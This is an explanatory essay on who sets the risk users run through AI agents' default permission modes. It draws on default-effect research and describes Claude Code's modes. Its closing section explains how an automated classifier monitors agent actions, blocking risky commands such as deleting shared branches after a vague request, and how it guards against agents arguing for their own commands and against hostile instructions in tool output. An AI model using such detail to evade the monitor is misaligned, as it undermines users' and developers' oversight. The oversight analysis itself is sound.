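# Default autonomy settings in AI agents: who decides how much risk users run

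## What a default autonomy setting is, and the claim about it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Its default autonomy setting is the preset that determines which actions it takes without asking first. A developer can change this default for a great many people in a day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so on 14 August 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent. Before then, new sessions started in manual approval, where the agent stopped and asked the user before most consequential actions. Afterwards, new sessions on several subscription plans started in automated review, where a second model allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

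The change affected users differently depending on their earlier choices. Anthropic announced a week ahead, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that people who had set no default would see a notice and start in the new mode. People who had picked another default might be asked once whether to switch, and anyone with a pinned default would keep it. Users who had set no default therefore went from manual approval on 13 August to automated review on 14 August without doing anything. Hall (2026) reported the switch on the day it happened in *PSA*, a short news item for 9to5Mac.

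### Agents, permission modes and risk exposure

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 deployed products, does not adopt one, but requires that a product can work with little oversight, pursue high-level goals, change things in its surroundings and handle vague instructions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, use a less demanding test, a language model combined with ordinary software so that it can call external tools. Defaults matter because an agent may run a faulty command itself, while a chatbot's faulty command does harm only if somebody runs it. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which commands an agent may run without asking.

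A permission mode is a named set of rules on what an agent may do without approval, and the user can usually switch modes. According to *permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, manual approval stops the agent before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Automated review sends such actions to a second model. Another mode, bypassPermissions, gives the agent full access with almost no checks. In a terminal, the user switches between the ordinary modes by pressing Shift+Tab.

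A default is the setting that applies to a user who makes no choice. Claude Code's startup routine follows that definition almost to the letter. The program takes the mode from the launch command if the user typed one there, then from a settings file if one names a mode, and falls back on the built-in default only when it finds neither. (Confusingly, the settings file still uses the word "default" as its value for manual approval, which is no longer what most interactive sessions start in.)

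Risk exposure is the expected harm that a user faces. It has three ingredients: how often the agent attempts dangerous actions, how many of them get through, and how bad they are. For several kinds of dangerous action, the total is a sum:

risk exposure = Σ (nᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ)

For each kind of action i, n is the number of attempts over some period, p is the share that get past whatever check is in place, and h is the average harm from one that does. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions a year, the check stops eight, and each of the other two costs the user $500. The exposure is $1,000 a year. If the check stopped only four and nothing else changed, the exposure would be $3,000. A permission mode mainly affects p, but it can also affect n. For example, Claude Code's automated review also nudges the agent to keep going without stopping for clarifying questions, and an agent that runs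 for longer has more chances to go wrong.

### Autonomy as a design decision

The August change did not change any model's capabilities. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) had already defined autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and argued that developers can choose that extent deliberately while holding the agent's abilities and environment constant. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

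Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, each named for the role left to the user. They run one example through all five levels with the same model, tools, computer and request, to show that only the user's role needs to change. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At the lowest level the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search queries and summarises a report when asked. With the user as a *collaborator*, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's tasks at any time. With the user as a *consultant*, the agent plans and carries out the work and asks for the user's preferences and direction. The user can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over the work. With the user as an *approver*,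 the agent makes contact only when it hits an obstacle or needs approval. In the example, it does so when it reaches a login screen, lacks an access key or needs the report's format confirmed. At the highest level the user is an *observer*, who receives a finished report and has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

Staufer and colleagues, a group that includes Feng, used the scheme to choose products for their index, admitting only those that reached at least the collaborator level.

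However, the scale fits permission modes only loosely. Manual approval in Claude Code is closest to the approver level, though it interrupts the user far more often than the agent in the example does. Automated review is higher because the user does less, but below the top level because the user can still step in. The scale also measures only what the user does and doesn't account for a second model that checks the work, so whether moving up the scale adds risk depends on whether the user or the reviewing model is better at stopping bad actions. Feng and colleagues also mostly assign an agent a single level, while Claude Code has several modes. Its developer decides which modes to offer and which one is the default, and the user can switch between them with a keystroke.

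### What a default is not

People easily confuse a default with a fixed limit, which no user can change. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found several fixed limits. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission policy covered, and they found no way to turn off these requests or approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had the opposite limit. They could not set any policy for that browser, and the agent did things there, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission elsewhere. The developer fully controls a fixed limit, so there is no need to count how many users keep it.

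Some settings are part default and part limit, because the user chooses an option but the developer has fixed some of what it does. The Claude chatbot offered three options for each permission: always allow, blocked, and needs approval. Michael and Roesner saw Claude approve the creation of an email draft by itself under "needs approval", and they could stop this only by revoking the tool.

A recommendation is advice that the software does not carry out. It can differ from the default, and only the default affects users who do nothing. For example, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. A user who never reads this advice and keeps the default will make those changes under automated review, like everything else.

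Active choice is a design with no default, in which the user must pick an option before going on. For example, a setup screen might show three modes, none of them ticked, and keep the Continue button grey until the user ticks one. The single question that Claude Code puts to people who had saved another mode comes close, but a user who declines keeps the saved mode, which therefore still acts as a default. With active choice, the user picks the starting setting instead of the developer, though the developer still writes the options and decides their order.

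### The argument

The claim that developers, through their presets, settle how much agent risk most people run can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Most users keep the preset.
2. The preset largely fixes their risk exposure.
3. Keeping a preset is not consent to the risk.
4. Whoever knowingly fixes a risk that others have not accepted is answerable for it.

Therefore the developer, not the user, decides how much agent risk most users run, and answers for it.

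The conclusion makes two claims. Premises 1 and 2 are factual, and if they are true, the developer decides how much risk users run. Showing that the developer is also responsible for that decision requires the other two premises, which are moral. Someone could accept that Anthropic sets the risk for most Claude Code users and still think those users agreed to it.

Premise 1, that most users keep the preset, extends to agents a pattern that researchers have found with other products. Lawyers and economists took an interest in software presets well before agents existed, and *Setting Software Defaults* (Kesan and Shah, 2013) drew on both fields and on computer science. The premise would be false if most agent users changed the preset, and they have a reason to do so that people filling in a pension form do not, because permission prompts repeatedly interrupt their work. They can avoid the prompts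 with a keystroke or an allow rule, which is a saved instruction that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. The premise could also be true but misleading about risk. Suppose that a tenth of users run nine-tenths of the sessions, and that all of them have changed the setting. Most users could then keep the preset even though most dangerous actions happen under other settings.

Premise 2 would fail only if n and h mattered far more than p, or if p were about the same in every mode. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) lends some support to the first possibility. It separates who must approve an action from what the action can reach, and it treats reversibility as a property of the action itself. Deleting the only copy of a file is just as final when a human has approved it. The second possibility would occur if users in manual approval approved nearly everything, because that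 mode would then allow about as much as full access does.

Some evidence on the other side comes from OpenClaw, an agent that users install and configure themselves. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) classified users' posts by the outcomes they described. Among 2,425 posts about what the agent could reach, the most common outcome was risk exposure, with 719 posts. These users wrote about the access they had granted at setup rather than harm they had suffered. One complained that the default configuration left the agent's administration panel open to anybody who found the user's internet address. If that is right, the default exposed everyone who didn't change it. But that default controlled network access, and the developer could have closed the gap without changing how often the agent asks for permission. The case therefore shows that defaults can determine how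 much risk users run, but not how much of that risk depends on the autonomy setting.

The third premise would fail if keeping a preset could count as agreement under the right conditions. A committee chair who asks for objections, waits and hears none can fairly treat the members' silence as agreement. For the same to apply to a preset, users must know that the setting exists, have a fair idea of what could go wrong under it, and be able to change it easily. Claude Code shows a notice with a link to the documentation the first time the built-in default starts a session in automated review, and switching takes a moment. Whether that is enough depends on what users understand from the notice. A critic of the premise could also argue that consent is too high a standard, and that a developer needs only a setting most users would accept if somebody explained it to them.

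Premise 4 depends on what "knowingly" and "answerable" mean. It would not apply to a developer that had no idea how users behave, or how well each mode stops dangerous actions, at least until the developer ought to have found out. Anthropic could hardly claim such ignorance about the August change, since it spent several months comparing automated review with users' own approvals before making it. "Answerable" could mean only that the developer owes users an explanation, or that it must pay when something goes wrong. The premise is easier to defend in the weaker sense. In the stronger sense, it would fail if choosing the least risky preset available were enough to meet the developer's duty, since every mode carries some risk and a product that doesn't make users choose a mode has to start in one.

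The claim would also fail if someone other than the developer or the user chose the default. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, points out that the person using an AI system is not always the person who selected its level of autonomy or who bears institutional responsibility for the results. Claude Code lets a company's administrators set a default for the whole organisation or turn automated review off. An employee at such a company who leaves the setting alone keeps the employer's default, which the employer may have copied from the developer without much thought.

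## How strongly defaults shape what people do: organ donation, pensions and privacy settings

The support for Premise 1, that most users keep the preset, comes from research on simpler defaults, mainly those for organ donation, pension saving and online privacy. Researchers in these fields usually measure the default effect, which is how much making an option the default increases the share of people who end up with it. This differs from the share of people who keep a preset, which includes those who would have chosen that option anyway. If 80% of people keep a preset and 75% would have picked that option on a form with no preset, the default effect is five percentage points, and whoever chose the preset had little influence on the outcome.

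### Organ donation

A country that transplants organs from people who have died needs a rule for those who never said what they wanted. Under an opt-in rule, only people who register count as donors. Under an opt-out rule, also called presumed or deemed consent, every adult counts as a donor except those who object. The behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published an experiment and two comparisons of countries in 2003, which made organ donation the standard example of a default effect.

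The experiment took place online with 161 people. Some imagined that they had just moved to a state where the default was not to be a donor, and could confirm or change that status. Others faced the opposite default, and a neutral group had to choose without one. Changing the answer took a single mouse click. Agreement to donate was 42% under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% in the neutral group. Most people in both default groups kept the status they were given. Compared with the neutral group, agreement was 37 percentage points lower under opt-in and three points higher under opt-out, though the three-point difference was too small to be statistically significant.

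The gaps between real countries were much larger. In four European countries with opt-in rules, the share of people registered as donors ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. In seven with opt-out rules, the share who had not objected ranged from 86% in Sweden to almost 100% in Austria. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) puts the averages at about 15% and 98%. However, these figures count everyone who did nothing as refusing under opt-in rules and as consenting under opt-out rules. Since few people fill in the form, a huge gap is almost guaranteed, however many organs are actually donated.

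Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donations from 1991 to 2001, controlling for differences in transplant infrastructure, education and religion. They estimated 14.1 donors a year per million people under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out. Even in the study that made the effect famous, a sixfold difference in recorded consent came with only about 16% more donors. Some of that increase may have come from differences between countries that the controls missed.

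Researchers can avoid this problem by following countries that changed their rule. Dallacker and colleagues did so for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, using records up to 2022. They modelled the odds that a person would become a deceased donor in a given year, with a separate trend for each country and an allowance for Covid-19. The odds rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the rule. After the switch, the odds were 1.7% lower than the trend predicted, with a 95% interval from a 3.5% rise to a 6.6% fall, which makes an average gain of 16% unlikely. Donations did not start growing faster after the switch either. The data favoured a model without the rule change over one with it by about 160 to 1.

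Five countries is a small sample, though. Dallacker and colleagues identified 39 presumed-consent countries, but most lacked reliable records from before the switch, and in some others doctors had been presuming consent before the law allowed it.

*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in, and found a slightly more favourable result. It estimated that switching added 1.2 deceased donors per million people, or 7%, with an interval from 0.7 fewer to 3.1 more. The average includes gains of about five per million in both Argentina and Wales and a loss of about three in England, which switched in the first months of the pandemic. But donations from living people, mostly of kidneys, fell by 29%. The paper's surveys and experiments suggest that people became less willing to donate while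 alive because they thought the new rule had already secured enough organs.

In their review *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel and colleagues (2019) are more optimistic about presumed consent, but they still see it as one factor among many and urge governments to invest in the staff and facilities needed to recover organs.

The best evidence in favour comes from Wales, which switched to an opt-out system in December 2015, more than four years before England did. Madden, Collett and colleagues (2020), in *The effect on consent rates for deceased organ donation in Wales*, found that by the end of their study the odds of consent were 2.1 times as high in Wales as in England. The gain took time to appear, and they saw it among brain-dead patients but not among those who died after their heart stopped. Donor numbers also rose more in Wales, from 18.0 to 28.9 per million people between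 2015 and 2018, compared with a rise from 20.0 to 24.3 in England, according to *Changing to an Opt Out System for Organ Donation* (2022).

Part of the Welsh rise was a recovery from 2014/15, when consent had dipped to 45.8%. Consent also rose across the rest of the United Kingdom over the same period, according to *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation*. The Welsh gain did not last. NHSBT, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, gives a Welsh consent rate of 57% for 2024/25 in its *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025), down from 69% four years earlier and about the same as England's. England had its own opt-out law by then, so the similar rates alone don't show whether opt-out works, but consent was falling in both countries under opt-out. Researchers at Bangor University have concluded that the rise in consent ministers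 expected did not happen, as Nation.Cymru reported in *Wales' landmark opt-out organ donation law has had little impact* (2025).

Donor numbers can also rise for reasons unrelated to the default. NHSBT's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) shows 75 deceased donors in Wales in 2025/26, up from 54 four years earlier. There were 38 brain-dead donors in each of those years, so the whole increase came from donors who were declared dead after their heart stopped. Madden and colleagues had found no effect of the law on consent in this group.

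The Netherlands is an even clearer case of a default that filled a register without changing much else. In 2020 it began asking every adult to record a choice, and entered those who did not reply as having "no objection". Registrations doubled from 7 million to 14 million. But *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of all potential donors for whom doctors obtained consent stayed at about 35% from 2017 to 2025. Asking everyone to choose had also prompted refusals. Among potential donors who died in intensive care and whose registration doctors had checked, the share on record as refusing rose from 16% to 39%. Where the register contained only "no objection", families refused donation in more than half of cases.

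Families matter so much because doctors in these countries consult them under either rule. In the UK in 2024/25, according to NHSBT, families supported donation in 86.5% of cases in which the patient had expressed a wish to donate, but in only 48.2% of those in which the law deemed the patient to have consented. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite similar figures from New England, where hospitals recovered organs from registered brain-dead patients 33 to 44 percentage points more often than from unregistered ones. Some of this gap probably arises because people who register may tend to have relatives who approve of donation. But registration also gives relatives evidence of what the patient wanted, which they almost entirely lack under a default.

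### Pensions

Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions is the usual example of a default that works. Many US employees can pay part of their salary into a retirement account called a 401(k), and employers often add a matching contribution. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large company that began enrolling new employees automatically at 3% of pay in April 1998. By mid-1999, 86% of those employees were taking part, compared with 49% of those who had joined in the year before the change, even though the earlier group had had longer to sign up.

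The preset also affected how much people saved. Many automatically enrolled employees kept both the 3% rate and the cautious default fund, a combination that few earlier recruits had chosen. Some would presumably have saved more if the company had left them to fill in the form. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001), in *For Better or For Worse*, found that higher participation raised average assets by about as much as low default contribution rates and cautious funds reduced them. Automatic enrolment still left far fewer people with no pension savings.

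The gap in participation also shrinks with time. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that, without automatic enrolment, about 55% of employees were taking part two months after joining and about 80% after twenty months. Researchers will therefore find a much larger default effect in the first few months than after two years.

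Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Smaller than We Thought?* how much automatic enrolment and automatic contribution increases add to retirement savings in the long run. They studied nine companies that introduced one or both policies between 2005 and 2011, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they took the account balance at the end of the job, after withdrawals and any employer contributions lost by leaving early, and converted it into the steady contribution rate that would have produced it. The calculation assumes that people who change jobs move to a company with the same kind of plan and behave the same way there.

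Extrapolating from employees' first year, much as early studies did, gives an average gain of 2.6% of income, but the full calculation gives only 0.6%. One reason is that employees who start without the default raise their contributions faster and make up much of the difference. Job changes also reduce the gain. Depending on the company, between 43% and 90% of employees left within five years, many of them before they fully owned their employer's contributions, and those who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

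Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the nine companies they studied may not represent the country, although data from larger samples suggest that similar losses occur elsewhere. They found some of their cases by looking for sudden jumps in the number of employees at a particular contribution rate. This method would miss defaults that had little effect, so any resulting bias would make the estimate too high.

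Most employees rejected the automatic increases, which makes them especially relevant to premise 1. Under auto-escalation, an employee's contribution rate rises every year, usually by 1% of pay, unless the employee objects. An earlier study had put acceptance at about 85%, but its data mostly ended before the first increase was due, so it could not count people who objected at the last minute. Choi and colleagues measured acceptance at 21 companies when the increases came due and found that only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

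Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, among clients of Vanguard, a large pension administrator. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their own sample may have been more aware of each date. If so, people are more likely to opt out of a default when they keep noticing it.

### The recorded setting and the final outcome

For both organs and pensions, the default changed the recorded setting much more than the final outcome. A simple formula shows why the two can differ so much:

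change in outcome = s × (q₁ − q₀)

Here s is the share of people whose recorded setting is different because of the default. For those people, q₁ is the probability of the outcome under the new setting, and q₀ is the probability that it would have happened anyway. If a default changes the recorded setting of 60 people in every 100, and raises the probability of the outcome among those 60 from 45% to 50%, it changes the outcome for three of them.

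In organ donation, s is large, but q₁ and q₀ are close together because doctors consult the family either way. In pensions, q₀ is high because many people would have joined later anyway, and withdrawals lower q₁. Studies that count ticks on a form measure s but not q₁ or q₀.

The same distinction applies to the premises about agents, since premise 1 is about the recorded setting and premise 2 is about the outcome. Evidence that people keep defaults, however strong, supports only premise 1. One difference between software and organ donation favours premise 2, because a program applies its settings automatically, without consulting relatives. But other factors can still prevent a setting from having its intended effect, as happened when Apple tried to restrict tracking.

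### Privacy settings

Privacy settings are the closest of the three fields to agent permissions, since they also determine what software may do without asking again. Steven Bellman, Eric Johnson and Gerald Lohse studied them early on in *To Opt-in or Opt-out?* (2001) and *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002). They asked people who had taken an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. 48% ended up on the list when they had to tick a box to be notified, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box *not* to be notified.

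That gap of 48 points reflects both the default and the wording, which also differed between the two questions. To separate the two effects, the researchers added versions in which the box was already ticked. With a ticked "notify me" box, 74% ended up on the list, and with a ticked "do not notify me" box, 69% did. Under either wording, the default accounted for about 26 points, and the wording accounted for the other 22 or so. A company that chooses the default normally writes the question too, so it controls both.

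Cookie banners, which ask website visitors to accept tracking, let researchers test such designs on people who did not know they were in a study. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Christine Utz and colleagues (2019) varied the banner on a German shopping site for more than 80,000 visitors. They estimated that fewer than one visitor in a thousand would agree to third-party cookies if the banner started with nothing ticked and required an active choice for each purpose. Most visitors had come to shop, and few would adjust a list of settings in either direction.

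Small changes in effort also affected what people chose. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues showed 40 people different consent banners as they browsed. Moving the "reject all" button from the first page to a later one raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but each person saw many banners.

In April 2021, Apple changed a privacy default for a large part of the world's smartphone users. Until then, iPhone apps could read an identifier that let advertisers follow people across apps, unless the owner had turned this off in settings. Under the new rule, App Tracking Transparency, an app could read the identifier only if the user agreed in a prompt. Flurry Analytics, a company whose software ran inside many apps, estimated that only about 4% of US users allowed tracking in the first weeks. Its later estimates were higher but still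 below half. Users had to answer the prompt, so the low figure partly reflects an active choice by people who disliked being tracked, as well as the effect of the default.

The effect on tracking itself was smaller. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. The rule made it harder for apps to use Apple's identifier, but the apps contained about as many tracking libraries as before, and the study found nine that used a company's servers to work out a shared identifier of their own. In the formula, Apple's default changed s a great deal, while companies that wanted the data worked to keep q₁ close to q₀.

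### The average effect and its spread

The organ donation and pension examples may be famous partly because their effects were so large. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 data sets to estimate a more typical effect. The data sets covered 73,675 participants and compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. On average, the two groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by an average of 27 percentage points.

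An effect of 27 points is big for such a cheap intervention. Still, if the default pushed people in only one direction, about 73 people in 100 would have ended up with the same option under either default. The average study therefore shows that whoever sets the default decides for a sizeable minority rather than for most people, though that may be enough to change which option the majority has.

The average is also a poor guide to any particular default. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten could have been due to chance, and two were clearly negative, meaning the preset drove people away. About 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, not sampling error. The standard deviation of the true effects, estimated from the published interval and the number of results, is nearly 0.6, so a new default could plausibly have an effect anywhere from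 moderately negative to more than twice the average. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) cites this spread to dispute earlier researchers' description of default effects as "law-like".

Jachimowicz and colleagues could explain only a little of the variation in how well defaults worked. Defaults worked better in consumer choices, such as buying a product or service, and worse in environmental ones. The researchers suggest that people may hold weaker preferences as consumers, but call this speculation. They found no detectable difference between field and laboratory studies, or between online and offline ones.

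Publication bias could inflate all such averages, because researchers and journals may leave disappointing results unpublished. In 2022 researchers publicly disputed how much this bias affected estimates for nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43, with defaults among the most effective at 0.62. They saw signs of moderate publication bias but thought the overall finding held despite it. In a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with statistical models that try to correct for missing results, and the average fell to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14.

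The lower figure doesn't establish that defaults do almost nothing, even though, taken at face value, it implies this about the typical nudge. Maier and colleagues' result for the group of nudges that includes defaults was inconclusive, and they noted that effects varied so much that some nudges might well work. Corrections of this kind are also least reliable when true effects differ widely. Jachimowicz and colleagues had run their own tests on studies of defaults alone and found that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature. Filling in the apparently missing studies raised their average from 0.68 to 0.80, although they warned that such tests can mislead when results vary this much.

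The pension evidence is harder to dismiss, because several research teams using payroll records from many companies have found large increases in participation. It seems safe to say that defaults often substantially affect recorded choices. The average size of the effect is much less certain, and applying it to a new product such as an AI agent would be a guess.

### Why people keep a preset

Researchers usually offer three explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes less effort than changing it, and people put off decisions they find tedious or unpleasant. They may also read the default as advice, assuming that whoever chose it had a reason. Or the default may become their reference point, so they notice what they would lose by switching more than what they would gain.

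Physical effort alone cannot explain the results. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, people could change the answer with one click, and opt-out still produced about twice as much agreement as opt-in. They did still have to think about their own death, however. For pensions, a modest cost may explain the effect. Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which joining, leaving or adjusting a plan costs an employee the equivalent of $250. In the model, this is enough to explain why new employees neither sign up quickly nor opt out when enrolled, because they may leave the job before they can keep the employer's contribution and can catch up later if they stay.

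David Tannenbaum and colleagues (2017) found that defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. This is the main evidence for the idea that people read defaults as advice. The effort of opting out would not explain the pattern, because a form takes the same effort to fill in whoever designed it.

The reference-point explanation is harder to test. In *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011), Isaac Dinner and colleagues had people choose between two kinds of light bulb, one of which was the default, and write down their thoughts as they decided. The default influenced which thoughts came first, and it had less effect on people who had to consider the alternative first. If defaults worked only by saving effort, the order in which people thought of the arguments would not matter.

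Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare the three explanations across their 58 data sets. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each mechanism. The default's effect was 0.32 standard deviations larger for each extra point on the scale for implied advice, and 0.31 larger when the design made the preset look like the status quo. Ratings for effort were unrelated to the size of the effect. However, the ratings were rough, and the status quo result weakened in a further check.

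The finding about effort probably reflects how the studies were designed more than how people behave. Few experiments make it hard to leave the default, whereas governments and companies sometimes do. Chile, for instance, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement. The cookie banners also showed that one extra page can matter a great deal.

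White and colleagues found that defaults also had more influence when people decided quickly, both in four experiments and in a pooled analysis that added four pilot studies. When decisions took longer, the default's advantage was trivial or absent. This fits the idea that people use the default as a shortcut, either to save effort or because they take it for advice.

The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a company makes a setting easier to change. If people keep the default because changing it takes effort, a one-key switch should lead many of them to change it. If they keep it because they think the company recommends it, most will still keep it, and may do so even when it suits them badly.

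### When people leave the default

Lauren Willis, a law professor, called defaults that people readily leave "slippery". In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), she argued that lawmakers had generalized too much from pensions, where employers and fund managers were mostly happy for employees to stay enrolled. Her main counterexample was a bank overdraft rule, under which banks earned more from every customer who left the default.

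Before 2010, many US banks automatically let customers overdraw their accounts with a debit card and charged a fee, often around $35, each time. In the summer of 2010, the Federal Reserve changed the default so that banks could charge these fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card purchases only if the customer had opted in. If a customer did nothing, the bank would decline the payment at no cost to them.

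Willis showed how banks countered each of the forces that normally keep people in a default. They made opting in to overdraft coverage nearly effortless, for instance with a button at cash machines, and repeatedly reminded people who had not answered. They recommended the coverage as protection, which replaced any advice people might have seen in the government's default. And they told existing customers that they were about to lose coverage they already had, so that customers would keep comparing their options with the old arrangement.

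Many customers also misunderstood the choice. In a 2011 survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, 60% of those who had opted in said an important reason was to avoid a fee for a declined card, although banks charged no such fee.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, reported in 2013 that the share of new customers who opted in ranged from less than a tenth at some banks to more than 40% at others. The same rule applied to every bank, so much of the difference probably came from how hard each one pushed customers to opt in. In 2017 the bureau sued TCF National Bank, alleging that it had designed its sign-up process to obscure the fees and had rewarded staff for enrolments. The bureau alleged that about two-thirds of TCF's customers had then opted in, more than three times the rate at other banks. TCF settled the next year and agreed to pay customers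 $25 million.

At most banks, the majority of customers kept the default. But those who overdrew often were considerably more likely to switch away from it, and they were the ones the rule could help most. The bureau later found that about 8% of accounts paid nearly three-quarters of all overdraft fees. The share of customers who kept the default therefore overstated how much protection it gave. Premise 1 could be misleading in the same way if heavy users of agents are more likely to change their defaults.

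Willis concluded that a default set by law will not hold when firms oppose it and have access to consumers, and when consumers find the decision confusing and are unsure what they want. A software company that picks its own default faces no such opposition, and can use its control over wording, timing and the effort needed to switch to keep users on it. Users may still switch if the default has a drawback they notice each time it takes effect, as the employees did when their pension contributions rose.

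## What agent products preset, and how the settings work

The developer of an AI agent chooses its starting mode, writes the list of modes, decides what each one allows, and can change any of this in a software update. A pension plan, by comparison, presets a contribution rate and a fund, and one page can explain both. Claude Code is the easiest agent product to examine because its public documentation is unusually detailed. By December 2026, it started interactive sessions in automated review on every plan. Three rival programming agents, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, have similar modes but have handled the starting mode differently.

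### The six modes of Claude Code

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed six modes. In the table, the working directory is the folder where the user opened the agent, and a subagent is a helper that the agent starts for part of a task.

| Value in the settings file | What runs without a prompt | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `default` (manual approval) | Reading files in the working directory, and a few other steps such as starting a subagent | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
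| `acceptEdits` | Reading and editing files, and common file commands such as copying and moving | Code the user is reviewing anyway |
| `plan` | Reading, plus commands that the second model approves where automated review is available | Exploring a project before changing it |
| `auto` (automated review) | Everything, subject to the second model's checks | Long tasks, fewer prompts |
| `dontAsk` | Reading files in the working directory, and tools approved in advance | Locked-down scripts |
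| `bypassPermissions` (full access) | Almost everything | Isolated machines only |

An agent that rarely asks for permission does not necessarily have much autonomy. In `dontAsk` mode, the agent never prompts the user because it refuses almost every action that would otherwise lead to a prompt. This suits a script that runs overnight with nobody there to answer. Full access also produces very few prompts, but it allows almost every action.

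In early July 2026, Anthropic relabelled the manual approval mode "Manual" throughout the interface but kept its old settings value, "default". Settings files now accept "manual" as well, according to the release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*. A user who sets the starting mode to "default" therefore gets manual approval, not the automated review that applies when no mode is set.

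In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab repeatedly switches from automated review to manual approval, then to `acceptEdits`, then to `plan`. Full access appears in this cycle only if the user enabled it when launching Claude Code. The first time, a dialog asks the user to accept responsibility for actions taken without checks, and the program closes if the user declines.

Switching from manual approval to automated review takes much less effort. The prompt for a shell command usually includes the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and when a user approves a plan, the first option normally starts automated review. Users who chose manual approval therefore get an offer to switch just when a prompt has interrupted them, much as banks put the overdraft button on the cash machine.

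### One command under automated review

An incident from Anthropic's internal log shows how automated review handles a risky command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article from when the mode was still optional, describes a user asking the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them.

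According to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, starting with the permission rules that the user or an administrator has saved. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule means Claude Code asks the user to approve it, and an allow rule usually lets it run immediately.

Claude Code next lets through read-only actions and most edits to files in the working directory. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can inspect them afterwards in version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. Listing the branches would pass at this point, but the command to delete them from a shared server goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

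The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands other than read-only lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for its own commands, and removes tool output because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions.

In the version the engineering article describes, the classifier worked in two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flagged the command, the same model reviewed the same material, reasoning step by step, which cleared many false alarms. The classifier compared the command first with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user had asked for. Anything the agent had chosen to do by itself counted as unauthorised until the user said otherwise.

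The deletion fails that test because the request was vague, the command is hard to undo, and the user may have wanted to delete only the branches on their own computer. The classifier blocks the command, and the agent tries something safer or asks which branches the user meant.

The agent originally received the reason for each block. Since version 2.1.208, according to Anthropic, it has received only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" in most sessions. The user normally sees a notification and can retry a blocked action, with manual approval, from a list of recent refusals.

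If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, automated review pauses and the prompts return. Automated review resumes when the user approves the action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and users cannot change either threshold. When a script runs the agent, there is no user to prompt, so the early version ended the process when it reached a threshold. By September, Claude Code instead withheld the action and let the agent continue.

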